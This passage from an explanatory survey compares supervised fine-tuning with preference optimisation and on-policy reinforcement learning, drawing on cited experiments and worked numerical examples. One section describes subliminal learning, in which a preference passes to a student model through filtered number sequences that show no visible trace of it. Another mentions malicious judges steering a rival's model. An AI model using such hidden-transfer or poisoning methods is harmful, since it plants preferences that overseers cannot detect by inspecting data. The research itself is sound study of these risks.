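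As K grows, the result approaches 69 per cent, the optimum at β = 1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for very large K, t rounds of SFT on the picks give the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t. Two rounds would therefore reach the 95 per cent in the last row of the table. With enough samples and a perfect fit, a developer can reach the target of preference optimisation using next-token prediction alone.

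Zhang and Ranganath measure the gain by how often the new model's completions beat the old model's. They prove that SFT on the winners of pairs gives a win rate of 0.5 plus twice the variance of the completions' average win rates. In the two-completion example it is only 55 per cent. If all of the model's completions are equally good, the variance is zero and SFT on winners teaches nothing. At the other extreme, if the model has a great many different completions and the judge never errs, the win rate is two thirds. This agrees with *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), where the win rate from taking the best of n samples is close to n/(n + 1) as long as no single output is likely. The best of 16 would win about 94 per cent of the time.

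These predictions assume a perfect fit. Zhang and Ranganath also tested them on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a judge model to relabel two preference datasets and then score the trained models. On the dataset for which they compare results with theory, SFT on the preferred samples and DPO with strong regularisation both performed about as predicted. RLHF fell well short of its higher prediction, even when it used the true judge instead of a learned reward model. Across many variants of the reinforcement learning objective on HH data, win rates ranged from 34 to 70 per cent, and no variant was consistently best. The theory ranks RLHF above DPO and DPO above SFT, but SFT is the easiest of the three to train and RLHF the hardest.

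All the formulas assume that the pairs come from the model being trained. In Hong and colleagues' OPT-350M pilot, another model had written the HH-RLHF replies, so this assumption did not hold. A perfect fit would have moved OPT-350M towards the other model's winners, which can also make many of the other model's losers more likely.

### When the rounds repeat

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly retrained only on picked samples converges on the completions with the highest reward and loses its variety. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they used a classifier's confidence as the reward, and retraining amplified the classifier's biases. Mixing in real data at each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best achievable distribution and still raises the expected reward above its starting level.

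Human judges may also change as they read what the model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' tastes drift towards the model's average output. Training only on the outputs they choose then has many possible end points, and an output with a large enough early lead takes over, whether or not people would have liked it best at the outset. With enough reference data in each round, there is only one end point and the early lead no longer matters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers the case where some judges are malicious and try to pull a competitor's model away from what its users want.

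### LIMA and its later tests

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment in favour of well-chosen examples. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, using the ordinary SFT loss and no sampling from the model. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and they wrote 200 themselves in a uniform helpful tone.

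Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard, and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The result was a surprise at the time, but these percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and people preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57 per cent of comparisons. The comparison with DaVinci003 also does not isolate the effect of RLHF, since the two models had different pretraining.

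The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner, and a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, and again on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the filtered version half a point more helpful on average, on a six-point scale. LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, and it answered 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts safely but only six of the ten with malicious intent.

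Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the same problems, using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24 per cent.

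This result is a problem for measuring preference learning with a judge. The LIMA copy had learned to give chatty explanations, which the judge rated highly, and whether the sum was right apparently had little effect on the rating. The result also suggests that some of LIMA's success in 2023 came from its style. In a separate analysis, Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 task examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. SFT could therefore improve reasoning too, but it needed more data, and data of the right kind.

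Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to define "superficial". They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how much shorter the program becomes if it can use a pretrained model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small set of weight changes or just a prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but a model that had also been post-trained needed far less. These findings give both camps some support, since a little information can produce strong performance but the best performance can require much more.

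### Filtering and preference-oriented SFT

Most SFT datasets are larger and lower in quality than LIMA's, so practitioners have to decide how to use them. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derive conditions under which a small dataset works better than the full one, even when an imperfect judge selects the examples, and confirm their predictions on ImageNet, a large image collection. Repetition can matter as much as selection. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of updates, training for more passes over fewer long reasoning examples works substantially better than training for fewer passes over more examples. This adds to the earlier doubt about ORPO's lead over an SFT baseline that was trained for fewer passes.

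Instead of throwing doubtful examples away, a developer can give them less weight. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, do this with a method called PoFT. They show each target answer to several models that have already been through alignment training, and write the loss as:

PoFT loss = −log σ(log P − log A)

Here P is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model in training gives the answer's tokens, and A is the same quantity averaged geometrically over the aligned models. The formula looks like the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares models and has no rejected completion. The "preference" is for the model in training to give the answer a higher probability than the aligned models do.

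The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight, A/(A + P). If P is 0.3, the weight is 0.67 for an answer typical of the aligned models (A = 0.6) and 0.25 for one that is unusual for them (A = 0.1). A strange or garbled answer therefore has less influence, but the model still learns to imitate it because the weight is never negative.

Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on three datasets and averaged its scores on six standard tests. PoFT raised the average from 61.9 to 63.5 on OpenHermes, which varies most in quality, and by less than half a point on the other two. Filtering the data did at least as well, with ordinary SFT on OpenHermes scoring between 64.0 and 64.7 after any of three published filters. Combining PoFT with a filter added about 0.2 points, so a developer with a good filter has little need of PoFT.

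None of this improved the models nearly as much as a preference stage did. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral models scored between 2 and 6 per cent after SFT or PoFT. Adding DPO on UltraFeedback raised the average to 25 per cent after SFT and 28 per cent after PoFT. The DPO stage also added new prompts and answers, and Fan and colleagues did not run SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen completions alone, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the penalty. Still, a gain of about 20 points is hard to explain by the extra text alone.

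### Training on text labelled good or bad

A developer can also keep the rejected responses and label them. Each training text then begins with a "good" or "bad" marker, and the model learns by ordinary next-token prediction what tends to follow each. When the model is used, the developer always starts it from the "good" marker. This method includes the rejected text in the SFT loss without a negative gradient.

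In the two-completion example, a model that fits the data perfectly gives the good completion a probability of 33 per cent after the "good" marker and 7 per cent after the "bad" one. SFT on the winners alone also gives 33 per cent, so in theory the losers add nothing to what users see. In practice, they may help a model learn what distinguishes the two groups. But if the model doesn't use the marker, it learns the average of the two probabilities, which is the same 20 per cent as before training.

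The labels are more useful if the developer uses both when sampling. Multiplying each completion's probability under the "good" label by the ratio of that probability to its probability under the "bad" label, then normalising, raises the good completion to 75 per cent. This exceeds the doubling limit in a single round, but it requires a second run of the model for every token and reintroduces the contrast between good and bad.

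Fan and colleagues tried a different form of label, adding 50,000 or 100,000 examples to OpenHermes that they had deliberately corrupted, some with mismatched answers and others with scrambled characters. They reversed the PoFT loss for these examples, which trained the model to assign them a lower likelihood than the aligned models did. The corrupted examples helped, but only because of this reversal. After several passes over the data, the model did better than one trained with PoFT on the clean data alone, and its best score was higher with 100,000 corrupted examples than with 50,000.

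### Filtering already uses a preference

A defender of the penalty can reply that most of these successes already depend on human preferences. Somebody has to pick the winner of each pair. LIMA's Stack Exchange answers were the top-voted ones, with a score of at least ten, so thousands of users had already compared them with the alternatives. Deciding when to stop training also required a judgement of quality, because held-out loss did not track how good LIMA's answers were, and the team selected checkpoints by hand.

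This reply is correct, and it narrows the dispute. A model trained by next-token prediction cannot learn what people prefer from text that nobody has selected or labelled. But once a preference has shaped the data, the model can learn it without a penalty in the loss. The remaining question is how efficiently it learns, since SFT on preferred responses alone makes no use of the rejected ones, which could help the model learn about mistakes.

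*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in reinforcement learning, where dropping all negative examples turns the objective into SFT weighted by reward. The objective then has an upper limit, so training cannot diverge as it can when the loss keeps lowering the probability of a bad completion. But the model also stays closer to the data it learned from, and soon needs fresh samples to keep improving. Several reinforcement learning methods that keep only good samples have this tradeoff.

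### Subliminal learning

In one set of experiments, SFT passed on a preference that no reader could have found in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pick up a liking for cats from lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the set-up and repeat it on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model goes through ordinary SFT on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

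The numbers carry the signal because the teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it generates. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded from the loss the tokens where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. When the student learns to match these digits, it evidently also acquires the teacher's preference.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

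The effect depends just as much on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers under the same prompt and 12.9 per cent with the prompt left empty. In another run, the model was trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt.

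Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. This fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whether or not LoRA is the cause, the experiments show that SFT can convey a preference without a rejected completion. They also show a risk for developers who rely on choosing examples well, because inspecting the examples would not have revealed what a model would learn from them.

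### What SFT changes in a model

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model during SFT by breaking its predictions down into the effects of combinations of words. For example, "laws", "of" and "motion" together make "acceleration" more likely. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, SFT removed many combinations that looked like noise, and after that it mostly overfitted. It rarely added reliable new combinations. One test of reliability, though, is whether a second model with a different design uses the same combination. Unless the second model has had the same training, this test would count a truly new combination as noise.

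Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared the internal activity of the small model Gemma 3 1B before and after SFT. The raw activity pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The similarity fell as low as 0.56 after both versions were processed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into more interpretable features. Part of this drop may occur because the autoencoder learned its features from the original model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did.

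Behaviour is better evidence of a learned preference, and SFT looks stronger by that measure. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that SFT on a narrow set of examples consistent with a written constitution made a helpful-only model less harmful in general. The model improved even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the training examples.

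In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages of training. They asked 550 questions on contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of a Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points. The stances in each dataset lean the same way as the shift it produced, although its makers collected it to teach models to follow instructions.

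Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little strong, since SimPO, one of the methods, moved the supportive share on climate change by 27 points. They argue that the change was small because the chosen and rejected completions in these datasets differ mainly in style and hardly at all in the values they express.

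To check this, they had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on these pairs. When the supporting answer was the chosen one, DPO raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points, more than SFT had moved any stance in the runs above. When the opposing answer was the chosen one, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, a stance the SFT model rarely took.

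## The view that a model must learn from its own outputs

According to a third view, the source of the completions matters as much as the loss. On-policy training samples completions from the current version of the model and scores them, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. The completions in a fixed dataset, such as those that Bhatia and colleagues used, can differ a lot from what the model being trained would write, so the training may correct mistakes that the model never makes.

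### Sorting the methods

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort the methods by whether they sample on-policy and whether they use a negative gradient. A method can have either property without the other:

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT on chosen completions | DPO, IPO |
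| On-policy | SFT on the model's own best samples | PPO, REINFORCE, on-policy DPO |

REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the log-probability of samples that score above average. It also has a negative gradient, meaning that it lowers the log-probability of samples that score below average.

The reward model that scores new samples in on-policy training has learned from the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly, so on-policy methods receive no extra human judgements. If they work better, it is because they make better use of the same information.

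### Bandit and length experiments

Tajwar and colleagues started with a bandit problem, a toy task in which every completion has a known reward. Each completion has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. In one version the reference model rarely produces the best tokens, and in the other it often does.

For the same total number of samples, SFT on the best samples learned faster with small, fresh batches than with large ones that went stale during training. The gap was much smaller when the reference model already favoured the best tokens. Among offline methods, adding a penalty for losing completions substantially improved SFT on the best samples, which then matched IPO. The penalty also helped less when the best tokens were already likely. With one-token completions, SFT on the best samples beat IPO.

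The next experiments used language models and artificial preferences about length. In "Min Length" the shorter completion always wins. In "Mode Length" the completion closer to the dataset's average length wins, and the reference model already tends to produce completions of that length. "Skew Length" also rewards short completions, but the researchers truncated 95 per cent of the completions in the data, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output.

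In Mode Length, SFT on chosen completions did as well as DPO, and it made little difference to PPO how fresh its samples were. In the other two settings, DPO did far better than SFT, and fresh samples helped PPO. Tajwar and colleagues also report where several methods ended up:

| Method | Bandit reward (higher is better) | Min Length (shorter is better) | Skew Length (shorter is better) | Hours, Min Length |
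|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| On-policy SFT, weighted by reward | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Combining on-policy samples with a negative gradient did best, or tied for best, on every task, and it was also fast. But on-policy sampling alone did not guarantee success. In Min Length, offline DPO beat on-policy SFT by a wide margin. It also beat PPO, though PPO's results varied widely. The ideal completion in these tasks is empty, so they test how far and how fast a method can move a model, not whether its answers get better.

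### Full-scale experiments and the case for offline SFT

In a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which a reward model replaces human raters. Training on more recent samples from the model again gave higher rewards, with both REINFORCE and on-policy SFT. Among offline methods, DPO improved on the reference model more than SFT on chosen completions did, and the same was true for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback.

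On both Pythia and Mistral, SFT raised the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions, as in the OPT-350M pilot. DPO produced a larger margin between them on both models. It lowered both log-probabilities on Pythia, but on Mistral it raised the chosen one and lowered the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because the two completions often come from models of different ability.

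They also tested how many times a method can reuse a sample before drawing new ones. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, because it ignores samples that the current model has moved too far from. SFT on the best samples improved with a second update, but too many updates held it back by pulling the model towards its old outputs.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that offline SFT can work well if the best completions are already likely under the reference model. This fits the earlier result that one round of SFT on winners can at most double a completion's probability. Developers can check whether good completions are likely enough by sampling from the reference model and counting how many the judge rates highly. Tajwar and colleagues expect the best completions to often be unlikely, because annotators tend to prefer much longer answers than people usually write.

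### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL, which puts the data first. It is large if the model almost never produces something common in the data, so the model has to spread its probability over everything it is shown, which is called mode-covering. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, which puts the model first and the ideal distribution P* from the derivation of DPO second. It is large if the model often produces something that P* makes rare, but leaving out a good answer adds little to it, so this behaviour is called mode-seeking.

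The difference is clearest in a model that cannot fit every good answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a greeting in a foreign language. The ideal distribution gives "Guten Tag" and "Buenos días" 49 per cent each, and the mixtures "Guten días" and "Buenos Tag" 1 per cent each. The model is so limited that it chooses the second word without regard to the first. It can choose each word with even odds, or it can commit to German and choose each German word 98 per cent of the time:

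| | Even odds | Committed to German |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mixed-up greetings | 50% | 4% |
| Forward KL (SFT) | 0.60 | 3.14 |
| Reverse KL (RLHF) | 1.27 | 0.67 |

SFT ranks a model that outputs nonsense half the time above one that has almost stopped writing in Spanish, because it penalizes the loss of Spanish more heavily, while RLHF ranks them in the opposite order.

Real language models do take earlier words into account, and their limits are less crude. Tajwar and colleagues therefore analyse a model that can fit the ideal distribution exactly. Both objectives then lead to the same place, but they take different routes, and developers usually stop training before the end. If p is a completion's current probability, q is its ideal probability and η is the learning rate, one update changes the completion's score (its logit, the number that the model converts into a probability) by:

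forward KL: η × (q − p)

reverse KL: η × p × (log(q/p) + KL(model, ideal))

With η set to one and invented probabilities for two equally good completions, A and B, and a bad one, C, the changes are:

| Completion | p | q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.59 |

The forward KL favours B, the good completion that the model produces less often, while the reverse KL favours A, the one it produces more often. This one step lowers the probability of the bad completion from 60 to 43 per cent with the forward KL and to 37 per cent with the reverse KL.

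The factor p in the second formula also limits on-policy training. If the model gives a good completion a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL barely changes the completion's score, while the forward KL still raises it by almost the full value of q. Because a model can't learn from an answer it never samples, the advice to train on-policy when the best answers are unlikely applies only to answers the model still produces occasionally. Demonstrations are the obvious way to introduce the other answers.

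The theory is weaker for DPO than for reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues prove only that, for any model, there is some set of preference pairs on which training with a negative gradient widens the margin at least as much as training without one, and a developer's dataset may not be such a set.

### The knowledge-gap argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave another reason for on-policy training in a 2023 talk, saying that SFT can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his example of a fine-tuning dataset with two questions about Star Wars. The first is about the film's genre, and the answer given is "Sci-Fi". The model learned this in pretraining, so the example trains it to report information it has. The second is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The answer given, "Solo", is correct, but if the film did not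 appear in the pretraining data, the example trains the model to answer confidently when it lacks the information.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg developed the argument in an essay that April. As Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, puts it, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A model should answer factual questions from what it knows, and otherwise admit that it does not know.
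2. Developers cannot tell what the model knows, so some of their demonstrations will contain facts it lacks.
3. From such a demonstration the model either memorises one fact, which is of little use, or learns the general habit of making up answers.
4. If the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them, made-up answers will mostly score badly, and it will learn to rely on its knowledge or abstain.

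Goldberg's argument covers only questions that the model must answer from memory. He thinks SFT works well for tasks such as summarising a text supplied in the prompt. He uses "reinforcement learning" for any method with an external scoring function, which would include SFT on the model's own best-scoring samples. He is therefore arguing for scoring the model's own answers, not for a negative gradient or any particular algorithm.

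Goldberg argues separately for negative feedback. In learning theory, a careless teacher who chooses all the examples can mislead the learner by leaving out an important one. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead.

Schulman and Goldberg both apply the knowledge-gap argument to models like Alpaca, which imitate the outputs of a stronger model. Training a small model to copy ChatGPT's answers teaches it to assert facts that only ChatGPT has learned. It may also teach the small model to say "I don't know" where ChatGPT did, even if the small model could have answered correctly.

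### Testing the premises

The second premise is true of an annotator who writes answers without consulting the model, but developers can test what a model knows. Before training, they could ask the model each question twenty times and replace the target answer with "I don't know" if the model never gets it right. Schulman himself said that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. This procedure uses the model's own outputs, but the training that follows is ordinary SFT.

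The third premise is an empirical claim, but Goldberg's essay reports no experiment to test it. A reader commented that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might teach it the new fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after reinforcement learning. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. The InstructGPT comparison is weak evidence about this premise because it counted invented details in tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument excludes such tasks.

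The fourth premise depends on the scoring rule. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing never lowers a model's score. If a wrong answer loses two points and "I don't know" earns zero, guessing raises the average score only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Goldberg proposes a graded reward of this kind and admits that it is hard to get right. The scorer must also know the correct answer. Schulman said that OpenAI's human raters rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that its reward model did not measure how much more correct one answer was than another.

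If a model never outputs "I don't know", the scorer also has no such answers to reward, so both authors would begin with some SFT. In Schulman's account, SFT teaches a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to express it.

Demonstrations cannot show a model where its own knowledge ends, because whoever wrote them was drawing on different knowledge. The same problem arises whenever the demonstrator has seen something that the model has not, such as a patient's earlier X-rays. Goldberg goes further and writes that the argument that a model must learn from its own outputs "provably holds", which is too strong.

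### Performance under new rules

The best-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under different rules. In the game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the rule each time.

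| Task under the new rule | Starting model (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. SFT made the model worse in every case. It also made the model worse when the rules stayed fixed and the images changed. When the model was trained on black suits and tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 per cent.

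However, all of these reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already been through some SFT. Without SFT, the model rambled so much that the scoring program could not find an answer to reward, and every run on the card game failed. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule. In the card game, a program checked each answer and the model could try again. Increasing the number of checks from one to ten raised the improvement under the new rule from 0.5 points to 6.

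The experiment therefore compares two whole recipes. The reinforcement learning recipe had on-policy samples, a negative gradient and a checking program, and the results don't show which of them helped.

SFT also depends heavily on its data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there is a generalization gap in vision-language models but proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT data. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that training directly on incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Perhaps a solution with a wrong final answer still contains enough good steps to be worth imitating.

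### Forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. When the models were equally skilled at the new task, the GRPO models had kept their old abilities almost intact, while the SFT models had lost a good deal.

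To find out why, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT: forgot more | SimPO: forgot more |
| On-policy | SFT on the model's own correct answers: forgot less | GRPO: forgot less |

SimPO is an offline method that, like DPO, contrasts a chosen completion with a rejected one. Penalizing rejected completions made little difference, and the result depended on the source of the completions. Shenfeld and colleagues note that work from the same year by Lai and colleagues had credited reinforcement learning's use of negative examples. The four-way test is good evidence against that explanation, but it covers one task and one small model.

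The proposed reason is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30 per cent of the time and in another 10 per cent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If the developer trains it only on its own correct answers, it ends up using the first wording 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is 0.92. If the developer instead trains it on demonstrations that always use the second wording, the model becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always right.

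The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, also predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in a toy image task and 71 per cent in the language models. (These figures use the KL divergence with the original model first, whereas the proof has the trained model first. In the toy task that order explained 93 per cent.)

With the right targets, SFT can do as well as reinforcement learning. In the toy task, a model had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

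### Learning only from right answers or only from wrong ones

SFT on a model's own correct answers is also a strong method for learning the new task itself. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that one version, RAFT, is competitive with PPO and GRPO, and that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts on which every sample was wrong. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so wrong answers have no effect on it.

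Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried the opposite as well. They sampled solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One copy learned only from its correct solutions, and another only from a penalty on its wrong ones. The tests measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded:

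| Training | MATH, 1 attempt (%) | MATH, 256 attempts (%) | AIME 2025, 1 attempt (%) | AIME 2025, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model that never trained on a correct solution did about as well as the others when given one attempt, and kept all of its original range on MATH. The model that learned only from correct solutions lost some of that range because it settled on a few ways of solving each problem. The AIME results over 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has 30 problems, so the increase from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent means two more problems solved.

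The gradient shows how a penalty alone can teach a right answer. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1, and it samples "Sydney". The penalty changes the three scores in proportion to +0.20, −0.24 and +0.04. "Canberra" gains five times as much as "Melbourne" because it was five times as likely. If "Melbourne" had been more likely than "Canberra", that wrong answer would have gained the most. The method therefore depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. Zhu and colleagues recommend their approach for models that are already strong, such as the Qwen models they used.

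With on-policy sampling, the penalty on a mistake also ends once the model stops making it, because the mistake no longer appears in the samples. Offline methods can keep lowering the probability of a rejected completion that the model would never write.

Models also learn more from some wrong answers than from others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, in one critical phase of training, an extra negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Near misses were the most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions that look plausible.

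The results for RAFT and for wrong-only training are compatible. With one attempt at MATH, learning only from correct solutions came within 2.5 points of PPO, and the drawback appeared only over many attempts. A developer whose users see a single answer can therefore get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning from the ordinary SFT loss, provided that the model generates the examples and their correctness can be checked. A developer who samples many answers and picks the best has more reason to penalise wrong ones during training. Zhu and colleagues came close to combining both advantages by keeping the full penalty for wrong solutions and giving correct ones a tenth of their usual weight. Their model scored 76.6 per cent on MATH with one attempt and 96.7 per cent with 256.

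## Why rejected completions become more likely during supervised fine-tuning

SFT raised the log-probability of rejected completions in the OPT-350M pilot, and Tajwar and colleagues saw the same on larger models. At each position, SFT lowers the score of every alternative to the target token, so the lack of a penalty on rejected completions cannot fully explain the increase.

### The gradient at a single token

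For example, the chosen sentence in a report on a chest X-ray of a patient with healthy lungs might be "There is no pneumothorax", and the rejected one "There is a pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The two sentences differ only in the third word.

At each position the model turns its tokens' scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The SFT loss at that position, also known as the cross-entropy, is therefore:

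loss = −log(probability of target) = −(score of target) + log(sum of e^score over all tokens)

Only the target appears in the part before the plus sign, but every token appears in the sum. Differentiating with respect to one token's score gives:

gradient = predicted probability − 1, for the target

gradient = predicted probability, for any other token

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write this as the predicted distribution minus the target distribution. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the target's score rises and every other score falls. Suppose that after "There is" the model considers only three words, and that we apply one step directly to the scores with a learning rate of one:

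| Next word | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
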